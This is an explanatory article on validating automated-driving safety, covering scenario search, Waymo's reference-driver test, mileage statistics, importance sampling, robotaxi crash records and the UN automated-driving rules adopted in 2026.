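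Sampling is the alternative. If testers draw cases as often as they occur in traffic, most will be easy, because most drivers who change lanes leave plenty of room. Liu and colleagues therefore sort possible cut-ins by the braking they demand. If the tested car brakes immediately, the minimum is

required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap).

The worked cut-in requires a deceleration of 7² / (2 × 20), or about 1.2 m/s². The team compared each case's required deceleration with how hard human drivers had braked in the recorded cut-ins. A medium-risk case needs braking within the hardest 10% of those events but not the hardest 1%, and a high-risk case needs braking within the hardest 1%. The team dropped trivial cases and cases that needed harder braking than any human in the data had managed. They drew 36 cases from the rest, with more from the high-risk end, and ran each three times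 because the system does not always behave the same way.

Autoware, an open-source driving system, passed tests of six out of 14 driving skills in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track. It failed a skill if it had a single collision in any run. The table shows some of the results.

| Situation | Cases | Share ending in a collision | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another car cuts in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
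| Pedestrian or cyclist crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Unprotected left turn | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Another car turns left across the path | 99 | 55.6% | Fail |
| Oncoming car enters the lane | 51 | 71.2% | Fail |
| Pedestrian or cyclist crosses elsewhere | 33 | 78.8% | Fail |

Autoware never hit the car that cut in, but it overreacted in 81% of cases, which the collision rule alone would not have detected. The researchers also tested a Tesla Model 3 on two of the skills on the physical track, and it passed both. They did this to show that the method works with real cars, and passing two skills is little evidence of how safely a Tesla drives.

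### Searching for failures with a danger score

A search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. To guide it, testers calculate a *danger score*, a number that measures how close a run came to failure. A pass-or-fail result is too coarse for this, because a run that avoids a crash by 10 m and one that avoids it by 10 cm both pass.

The smallest gap during the run is one such score. Another is *time to collision*, the gap divided by the closing speed. At the start of the worked cut-in, it is 20 / 7, or about 2.9 s. Different scores can rank the same runs differently. A car that closes at 10 m/s on a gap of 20 m has a time to collision of 2 s and must brake at 2.5 m/s². A car that closes at 20 m/s on a gap of 40 m has the same time to collision but must brake at 5 m/s². For traffic rules, the score might be how far the car rolls past a stop line.

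*Evolutionary search* works on a small population of cases:

1. Run some random cases and calculate their danger scores.
2. Keep the most dangerous ones.
3. Make new cases from them, by changing a value (*mutation*) or by combining values from two cases (*crossover*).
4. Run the new cases, store any failures and return to step 2.

The next table applies this to the cut-in. The ego car reacts after 1 s and brakes at 6 m/s². The danger score is the smallest gap, and each round keeps the two most dangerous cases.

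| Round | Case | Origin | Ego speed (m/s) | Other car (m/s) | Initial gap (m) | Smallest gap (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | Random | 25 | 18 | 20 | 8.9 |
| 1 | B | Random | 22 | 20 | 30 | 27.7 |
| 1 | C | Random | 28 | 19 | 35 | 19.3 |
| 1 | D | Random | 24 | 21 | 15 | 11.3 |
| 2 | E | A with a faster ego car | 27 | 18 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 2 | F | A with a longer gap | 25 | 18 | 24 | 12.9 |
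| 2 | G | Speeds of A, gap of D | 25 | 18 | 15 | 3.9 |
| 2 | H | D with a slower other car | 24 | 19 | 15 | 7.9 |
| 3 | I | Speeds of E, gap of G | 27 | 18 | 15 | Collision |
| 3 | J | G with a faster ego car | 26 | 18 | 15 | 1.7 |
| 3 | K | E with a shorter gap | 27 | 18 | 18 | 2.3 |
| 3 | L | E with a faster other car | 27 | 20 | 20 | 8.9 |

Case I ends in a collision at 3 m/s. A car that reacted after 0.9 s would have avoided it, so the search found a case near the limit of what this system can handle.

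Random testing would have done about as well here. If the speeds and gap vary uniformly over their ranges, roughly 8% of all cases end in a collision, so a tester would expect to find one in about twelve draws. Search is worth the effort when failures are much rarer or there are many more parameters. It also needs limits, because this search, if left to run, would move towards an ego speed of 30 m/s, another car at 15 m/s and a gap of 10 m, where avoiding a collision would require braking at more than 11 m/s² even with an instant reaction. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of driving models, treats a collision as unavoidable if braking at up to 8 m/s² could not prevent it.

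*Reinforcement learning* can control the other car during a run. Every tenth of a second, a program observes both cars and chooses whether the other one steers, brakes or accelerates. It receives a reward for bringing the ego car closer to a collision, and over many runs it learns which moves do so. In *SPHINX*, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar early method, Adaptive Stress Testing, which looked for failures that were likely to occur, since finding a very strange manoeuvre is less useful. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, object that reinforcement learning needs millions of rounds of training and a complicated reward.

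A scenario search depends on the score that guides it. Do and colleagues note that the search may exploit a quirk of the simulator or keep finding variations of one crash. Two scenarios can also have the same score for different reasons, such as late recognition of a car in one and unstable steering in the other. If the driving network is poor, almost every scenario ends in a crash and the score no longer helps to choose between them. Kim and colleagues' score for Apollo is a weighted sum of the average distance to the other car, average distance from the lane centre and average angle to the lane. Averages are a questionable choice, since a car that comes within 20 cm of another for one second and stays far away for the rest of the run can look safer than one that follows steadily at 10 m.

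### Scenarios from language and video models

Language models can write scenarios from a description. Chandra Shekar and Arab's method uses the hazard analysis to fill in a template with the type of scenario, the road users, the weather, the event that triggers the danger and the parameter ranges. A language model then turns the template into code for the CARLA simulator. Of 200 generated scenarios, 94.2% had no syntax errors, 91.5% matched the description and 89.3% contained every required element. The incomplete scenarios are the bigger worry, because the car can easily pass a test if the code runs but leaves out the triggering event.

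Hodge and colleagues add feedback to scenario writing. One language model drafts a scenario from the system's safety requirements and a description of its surroundings, and a second model criticises the draft. The revised scenario then runs in a simulator. If the results show an edge case, the first model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise, it tries something new. The process runs on a laptop, so a small company could use it without sending its data elsewhere.

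Do and colleagues doubt that a language model can find a particular driving network's weaknesses from its general knowledge of traffic, so their method examines the network first. For each frame, it estimates which parts of the image influenced the decision, how much of that influence came from irrelevant areas such as the sky, how uncertain the network was, and how steady its steering and braking were. A model that can interpret images uses this evidence to diagnose the failure, and a language model writes new scenarios based on the diagnosis. For example, if the network detected a stationary bus but did not brake, the next scenarios contain more obstacles of that kind.

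Video models generate camera images, usually from a few recorded frames and a description of what should happen next. For a closed-loop test, the model has to generate each new frame in response to the car's steering and braking. Scoring the test is also harder than in an ordinary simulator, which tracks every object's position. With generated video, the tester must first estimate the distance to another car from the images.

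Generated scenarios may also be unrealistic, and language models are not yet reliable judges of that. In *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked three models to judge driving scenarios from a dataset whose makers had enforced realism, along with slightly altered copies. GPT-5 judged them correctly 61% of the time, Mistral Small 3.2 74% and Llama 4 Maverick 80%. The researchers treated all of these scenarios as realistic, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100%, and the test does not show how well the models would spot an unrealistic one.

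### From a failed run to its cause

Once a run fails, the tester tries to *minimise* it by removing everything that is not needed for the failure. In case I, she might take away the surrounding traffic and the rain and check that the cars still collide. She can then narrow down the values. At these speeds, a gap of 15 m leads to a collision and 20 m does not. She tries 17.5 m, 16.25 m and about 15.6 m. Only the last ends in a collision, so the limit lies between about 15.6 and 16.25 m.

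She then sorts the failures, because a search may find the same fault hundreds of times. Kim and colleagues turned 712 starting scenarios into 20,635 tests of Apollo, which produced 520 failures. They sorted these into 156 groups by the type of failure, the movements of the two cars and Apollo's internal error messages. Manual analysis traced the groups to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown.

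The figure of 520 failures is less alarming than it sounds, because at most 113 were collisions by the researchers' own classification. The pass/fail rule also counted standing still for too long and not completing a mission, such as reaching the destination or making an emergency stop. These accounted for most of the other failures.

Some causes lay entirely in the planning software. Apollo allows a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes are no more than 3.8 m apart. On one road the distance was 3.88 m, so Apollo could not plan the lane change it needed and stopped. In another case, it recalculated its route just after its front bumper had crossed the line at a stop sign. The software no longer recognised the situation as a stop sign, but it left in place the virtual wall it had used to make the car stop, so the car never moved again. Adding fog to the camera images would not have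 revealed either fault. The team wrote patches for four of the 15 causes, and those failures disappeared.

To see whether the search helped, Kim and colleagues compared it with simpler methods, running each for nine hours. Random testing found 4 distinct faults and nothing new after the third hour. The full method found 10, but only 7 when either the systematic starting scenarios or the evolutionary search was removed. The advantage over random testing is large, but the researchers don't mention repeating the runs, so the difference between 7 and 10 could be partly luck.

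### Waymo's test against a reference driver

A collision in a test does not show whether a good driver would have avoided it, so Waymo puts a simulated human driver in the same scenario. This *reference driver* is sober and always watches the developing conflict, which Kusano and colleagues acknowledge makes it better than any real population of drivers.

The reference driver's response time depends on how suddenly the danger develops:

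response time = *a* + *b* × (time the surprising event takes to unfold).

Waymo fitted this line to recorded human responses. Lowering *a* makes the model driver respond faster and the test stricter, and Waymo uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. If *a* is 0.8 s, *b* is 0.8 and the cut-in takes 0.5 s to unfold, the model driver responds after 1.2 s. In case I, with braking at 6 m/s², the model driver would also collide, so the tested car's collision would not make its result worse than the model's. The model also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best, whereas a human has to choose without knowing the outcome.

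Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by the type of conflict and the other road user. In each group, the taxi must have no more collisions than the reference driver, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury than that driver. Testing by group prevents good results with cars from hiding poor results with cyclists. A collision counts as likely to cause serious injury if the estimated probability is at least 5% for a crash between vehicles, or at least 1.5% for a child on foot. The overall collision count excludes impacts solely to the rear of the taxi and collisions while it is stationary, but the serious-injury count includes rear impacts.

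Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in simulation, 48% of them with pedestrians or cyclists, then repeated them all with light fog. To check the simulator, the engineers also staged about 70 scenarios on a track, using soft mannequins and the same software, and required the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests.

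Kusano and colleagues report that the taxi met the standard in every group, but they do not give the number of collisions for either driver. Waymo designed the test, chose the values for the reference driver and reported the result itself. The paper dates from 2022, and its authors expected the method to change.

Comparing software releases against a reference driver can prevent misleading conclusions from collision counts. In one case, a new release had more collisions with crossing pedestrians than the previous one. The new release braked earlier and harder, while the old one had braked lightly and passed close by. This change also altered when the reference driver began to react. Measured against that driver, the difference between the releases shrank to a single collision, whereas the collision count alone would have made the more cautious release look clearly worse.

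The comparison depends on how well the reference driver imitates people, which is hard to get right. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) tests a different model of human drivers. The model closely matched drivers' median response times, but in one type of incursion by another vehicle it typically steered at least half a second too late. A reference driver with that flaw would make the tested car look better than it is.

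### What a discovered failure proves

A single failure disproves the claim that a system always handles a scenario. It shows that this version of the software can fail in this simulator with these parameter values. Developers can replay the failure, look for its cause and check a repair, as Kim and colleagues did with their four patches. Whether the same failure would happen on a road depends on how closely the simulator matches the road. The simulator's accuracy probably matters less for a fault in the planning logic, such as the forgotten wall at the stop sign, than for a fault in reading camera images.

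The number of failures is much harder to interpret. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Apollo failed in 520 of 20,635 runs (2.5%). The search deliberately returned to situations that had already scored as dangerous, and a better search would have produced a higher percentage from the same software. The 2.5% is therefore not Apollo's failure rate across all drives, or even across difficult ones. In the cut-in example, 8% of evenly spread cases end in a collision, but if the search continued around case I, most of its runs would end in one. In real traffic the share would presumably be far lower, because few drivers pull in 15 m ahead of a car that is going 9 m/s faster.

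In a separate test, Liu and colleagues estimate a crash rate using importance sampling, which means they make dangerous manoeuvres more frequent and then correct for the increase. Waymo's 13,000 scenarios are not weighted by how often each one occurs, and Kusano and colleagues say they are not trying to estimate a crash rate.

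## The case for counting failures in real operation

People who count failures in real operation argue that acceptable risk is a rate that can be measured only under real conditions. Ordinary driving exposes a car to situations at their real frequency, including situations that nobody thought to list.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the missing quantity as the probability that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from all those it will meet, weighted by how often each occurs. Testers can cover 100% of a scenario list and still not know this probability. Finding more faults also doesn't always make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years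 of operation. Repairing ten such faults prevents about one failure in 500 years, while repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents a hundred over the same period. Random driving tends to find the common faults first, but the paper concludes that neither random driving nor scenario-based testing is better in all circumstances.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability that it passes all *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence rules out every value of *p* that would have given a clean record less than a 5% chance. With confidence *C*, the largest value she cannot rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, so

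p = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n).

After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same limit applies to random perturbations of an image. A car that handles 300 cut-ins without a collision could still collide in 1% of cut-ins, and an inspection camera that catches 3,000 cracked castings in a row could still miss one in a thousand. A system that fails at exactly the limiting rate would produce such a clean record about one time in twenty.

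### The mileage argument

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applied this formula to driverless cars by treating each mile as a run. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

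Real fleets will have failures, so the report also calculates the mileage for two harder tasks. All figures in the table assume 95% confidence.

| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No failures so far, so the rate is at most the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
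| The rate is 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the second row is high because a precise estimate requires many deaths. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which would occur over 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The last row gives the mileage needed for an 80% chance of proving that a fleet is 20% safer, if it really is. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety before release by test-driving alone.

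Even a much safer fleet could fail the zero-death test. If its death rate were 80% below the human rate, it would average 0.6 deaths over 275 million miles, which gives about a 45% chance of at least one death.

Fleets have grown a great deal since 2016. Waymo (2026) analysed just over 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, and the company's total had reached 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months. But the objection to test-driving before release still applies, because Waymo covered these miles with passengers on board and other people on the road.

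One way to reduce the mileage needed is to count crashes, which are more frequent than deaths. Bishop (2016) proposed this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a system-safety mailing list. He argued that seat belts and airbags will protect people in driverless cars too, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths. By his reading of RAND's graph, a hundred cars could collect the necessary million miles in a year. However, crashes are a good substitute for deaths only if driverless cars have roughly the same mix of mild and severe crashes as human drivers.

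### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats miles as independent and the failure rate as constant. But the cars in a fleet usually run the same software, so one bad update can cause similar failures in many of them within days. A million miles from such a fleet therefore provide less information than a million independent trials. An update also changes the system under test, so strictly the count should start again after each one, which would leave a company that updates monthly with very few relevant miles. Moving to another city changes the driving conditions, so the failure rate may change too.

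The death rate from human driving also changes. According to Kalra and Paddock, it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, in large part because vehicles improved. A driverless car with a lower death rate than an old average may still have a higher one than a new car with a human driver.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accept a constant failure rate as an approximation, partly because a simple backup system that can stop the car may keep the overall rate steady while the neural networks change. They reject the common practice of basing safety claims on a decline in disengagements, the occasions when control passes to the human driver. Such trends help with planning, but they do not show how often the car would crash if the driver did not intervene.

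### Adding what engineers already know

RAND's calculation leaves out everything engineers learned before the road test. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge in a *prior*, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and then updates the prior with the test results. But no engineer can honestly state a probability for every possible rate, and when there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior.

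The 2020 paper uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what she can defend, and the method takes the least favourable prior that fits. Suppose design reviews and simulations make her 90% sure that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. That gives odds of 9 to 1. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% just above the human rate, where a clean record has the most trouble exposing it. She needs odds of 19 to 1 to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, so the road test must multiply her odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. If *h* is the human death rate, *g* the engineers' goal and *n* the number of miles without a death, the odds grow by a factor of about

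e^((h − g) × n).

If *h* is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and *g* is a hundredth of that, the required distance is 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's. An assessor who starts only 10% sure has odds of 1 to 9 and must multiply them by 171, which requires 476 million miles.

After one death, the confident assessor would need about 1.6 billion miles by the same formula, instead of 69 million, to make the same claim. This is because her prior allows for an almost perfect car, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death would be so improbable for such a car that it counts heavily against the engineers having met their goal. This may be too harsh, but it shows how much of the reduction in miles depended on a confidence that one accident can undermine.

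The method also covers changes in roads or software. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, which is enough to support the claim there. If the assessor is 99% sure that a second city is no more dangerous, the car needs another 19 million miles there. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than it needed in the first city. The same figures apply to a software update that engineers believe is no worse than its predecessor.

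Less demanding targets require a manageable number of miles. Zhao and colleagues give the example of driverless vehicles in restricted places such as farms or industrial sites. To support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 miles, the confident assessor needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles, while RAND's method requires two to three times as many.

Records must also show what kind of failure occurred. A safety monitor, for example, can brake for no reason or fail to brake when it should, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't distinguish between these errors. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that an assessor who tries to allow for the missing detail can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

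### From dangerous scenarios to a rate

*Importance sampling*, the method behind Liu and colleagues' crash-rate estimate, allows scenario tests to produce a rate without billions of ordinary miles. It corrects for the extra dangerous cases by giving each result a weight. If p(x) is the probability of scenario *x* in traffic and q(x) its probability in the test, each crash in that scenario counts as

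p(x) / q(x)

of a crash. The estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is close, but testers make 500 of their 1,000 runs close. The taxi crashes in 60 of those 500 runs and in none of the 500 ordinary ones.

| | Share in traffic, p | Share in test, q | Weight, p/q | Crashes | Weighted crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
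| Close cut-in | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 60 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary cut-in | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 0 | 0 |

The crash rate is 0.12 / 1,000, or 1.2 crashes per 10,000 cut-ins, although 6% of the test runs ended in a crash. Testers who drew cut-ins at their natural frequency would need about half a million runs to see 60 crashes.

The estimate depends heavily on the zero in the second row. A single crash in an ordinary cut-in would have raised it almost eighteenfold. By the 3/n rule, 500 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6% in ordinary cut-ins, about 50 times the whole estimate. The estimate is therefore reliable only if the testers have other grounds for believing that ordinary cut-ins are safe, or run many more of them. It also depends on the traffic data. If close cut-ins are three times as common as the testers think, the true crash rate is three times the estimate.

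*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied the idea to lane changes and searched iteratively for the test distribution that gives the most accurate estimate. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) used a neural network to find a good distribution. Its method needed 43 times fewer runs than plain sampling to reach a relative error of 10%.

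Long drives with many other cars are harder because the weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of all its decisions. A hundred decisions with a weight of 0.9 each give 0.00003, and a hundred with a weight of 1.1 give nearly 14,000, so a few runs can dominate the result. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) addressed this by training the surrounding cars to become dangerous only at critical moments. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, the method removes long stretches where everyone behaves as expected and keeps events such as a driver running a red light. The team then tested a real car on motorway and city test tracks, with simulated traffic around it. The method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic and, with the weights applied, did not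 bias the crash rate.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) builds on this work by using dense reinforcement learning to adapt the surrounding traffic to the car under test. All these methods estimate how often the car would crash in a model of traffic. A hazard missing from the model does not affect the estimate, however often it occurs on the road.

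### The robotaxi record

Waymo now has enough driverless miles to count most outcomes directly, except deaths. Its safety page covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026, of which 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and nearly 9 million in Atlanta. The table compares crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

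| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance affects the estimate more. A 95% interval around a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the human figure is exact, the reduction is between 85% and 99%. For crashes with any injury, about 183 against an expected 1,024 for human drivers, the same calculation gives a reduction of 79% to 85%.

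The reduction also varies with the type of crash. These are the numbers of injury crashes over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
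| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes. In many of Waymo's rear-end crashes, the other driver probably hit the taxi. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million earlier miles with safety drivers, found only one case, a simulated one, in which Waymo's car ran into the vehicle ahead. The different mix of crashes weakens Bishop's assumption that crashes are a proxy for deaths, since rear-end collisions in city traffic are presumably less deadly than collisions at intersections.

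Waymo's peer-reviewed studies found similar reductions over fewer miles. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025) and divided crashes into eleven types.

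Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have more safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The reinsurer Swiss Re conducted the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

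The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, made its own comparison from crash reports that companies filed between 2021 and 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had a 68% lower rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police, and an 81% lower rate of injury crashes, than human drivers. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

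Other companies' records support much weaker conclusions. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers over about a million miles, while Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had a significantly higher one over about three-quarters of a million. IIHS also counted ten police-reportable crashes for Zoox, another robotaxi company, but only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so Zoox's crash rate is unknown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that files reports, but it compares only the mix of crash types, not how often crashes happen.

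### Disputes about the human benchmark

Much of the disagreement over these figures is about the human side of the comparison. Until an amendment to the federal reporting rules took effect in 2025, robotaxi companies had to report minor scrapes that most people would never mention to the police. The damage thresholds for companies and ordinary drivers are now closer, but IIHS considers companies still more likely to report every crash that qualifies. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. IIHS therefore removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. These judgements are reasonable, but another researcher could make different ones.

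Human drivers also leave many injury crashes unreported. Waymo assumes that 32% are missing from police data and raises the human injury rate to compensate. This correction comes from national data and may not fit each city, but without it, Waymo's 82% reduction would still be about 74%.

Comparing crash rates that count different things can be misleading. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi fleet's rate counts each of its own cars that crashes, so it should be compared with 3.3. If it were compared with 1.9, a fleet that matched human drivers would appear to have a crash rate over 70% higher than theirs.

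Crash rates also depend on the roads. Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. The company leaves freeways out of the human data and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, but it lacks the mileage data to adjust for time of day. Results also depend heavily on the method. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The figures cover different outcomes and years, so both may be right, but neither is a general safety rating for the city.

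The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which is appropriate for asking whether robotaxis reduce harm on today's roads. Finding out whether robotaxis drive better than a sober, attentive person requires another comparison, and Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers.

Waymo's crash count misses some problems. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data also leave out such vehicles. Failures around school buses, construction zones and floods appear only if they lead to a crash. Waymo also pools results from every software version since the service began, so the average could hide a recent update that made the cars worse.

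### Why deaths are harder to judge

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275-million-mile threshold. With one death, the 95% upper limit would be about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.09, so the data could not show that the taxis were safer.

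The strong result for serious injuries makes a lower death rate plausible, but it does not measure one. Deaths may come disproportionately from rare situations, such as high-speed collisions on freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. To learn more about deaths, Waymo returned to scenario-based testing, reconstructing fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its software in each driver's place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

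## The case for combining all the evidence in a safety case

Supporters of safety cases think every kind of evidence leaves gaps, as Waymo's road record does for deaths. They want the developer to state exactly what it claims about the system's safety and to support that claim with model tests, scenario tests and road records together. Engineers in nuclear power, railways and offshore oil have written safety cases for decades.

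### A small worked argument

Suppose a company wants to release an improved version of the motorway function from the worked cut-in example. It claims that, within the operational design domain, the function has at most one collision per 10 million km with a car that cuts in closely. The company divides this claim into four sub-claims. All the figures are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
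| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close cut-ins occur at most once per 10,000 km | 240 of them in 3 million km of driving logs | The logs represent the roads where customers will drive | Customers use a busier ring road |
| The function collides in at most 1 in 1,000 of them | 3,000 simulated runs, drawn as often as they occur in the logs, without a collision | The released software is the tested software | An update changes how the car brakes |
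| The simulator is no kinder than the road | 60 runs on a track, each with a gap at least as long as in its simulated copy | The match also holds at speeds nobody staged | Hot brakes are weaker than simulated ones |
| Fog does not change these results | On altered images, the network detects the other car in 95% of frames down to 150 m visibility; in thicker fog, the function hands over to the driver | Artificial fog resembles real fog | Spray hides a car for many frames in a row |

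One close cut-in per 10,000 km, multiplied by one collision per 1,000 close cut-ins, gives one collision per 10 million km. The company also needs the sub-claims about the simulator and fog to apply its simulated result to the road, although they do not enter the multiplication. The 95% upper limits are about 0.9 close cut-ins per 10,000 km, from the logs, and a 0.1% chance of collision per close cut-in, from the clean runs. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the company can be at least 90% confident that both hold, before it considers any doubts about the simulator or the fog.

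A *defeater* is a reason why the argument might fail. If close cut-ins are three times as common on the ring road, the company can support a limit no lower than three collisions per 10 million km there, even though every test result is still correct. A collision in one of the 3,000 runs would also be a defeater. It would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.16%, and the company would need about 1,750 more collision-free runs to bring it back to 0.1%. If the company repaired the software instead, it would have to start counting runs again from zero.

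### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted rules for fully automated driving that are based on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). WP.29 belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but the United States, China and Japan also take part. It adopted two parallel texts because countries check vehicles differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

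Regulation No. 185 will enter into force on about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. The United Nations (2026) sent them the text on 30 July, with the number 185 still in square brackets, and gave them six months to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which is too early for this regulation.

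The global technical regulation does not bind anyone automatically. Each country starts its own process to adopt some or all of it, and must explain in writing if it cannot, according to *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. China has already published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

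The two UN texts have the same main parts:

| Part | What the manufacturer does | What the authority does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety management system | Manages risks, suppliers and changes over the vehicle's life | Audits the system |
| Testing | Tests in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and shows that the simulation is credible | Assesses the test environments |
| Safety case | Sets out claims, arguments and evidence, and obtains an independent review | Assesses the case and may run its own tests |
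| Monitoring after release | Records safety data and reports serious events | Follows how safely the vehicles drive |

A few runs that match measurements are not enough to prove that a simulation is credible. UNECE's earlier guidance on testing automated vehicles lists five properties to examine: what the simulator can model, how closely its results match measurements, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the system under test. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the American car industry, complained that the January draft extended to the qualifications of individual staff who work with the simulator. The guidance's attention to user training may explain that requirement.

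The rules require a system to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" but do not define that driver in numbers. Britain proposed guidance under which the manufacturer explains how it applies the standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). The manufacturer could compare the car with a reference driver, as Waymo does, or show that the car behaves as a careful driver would.

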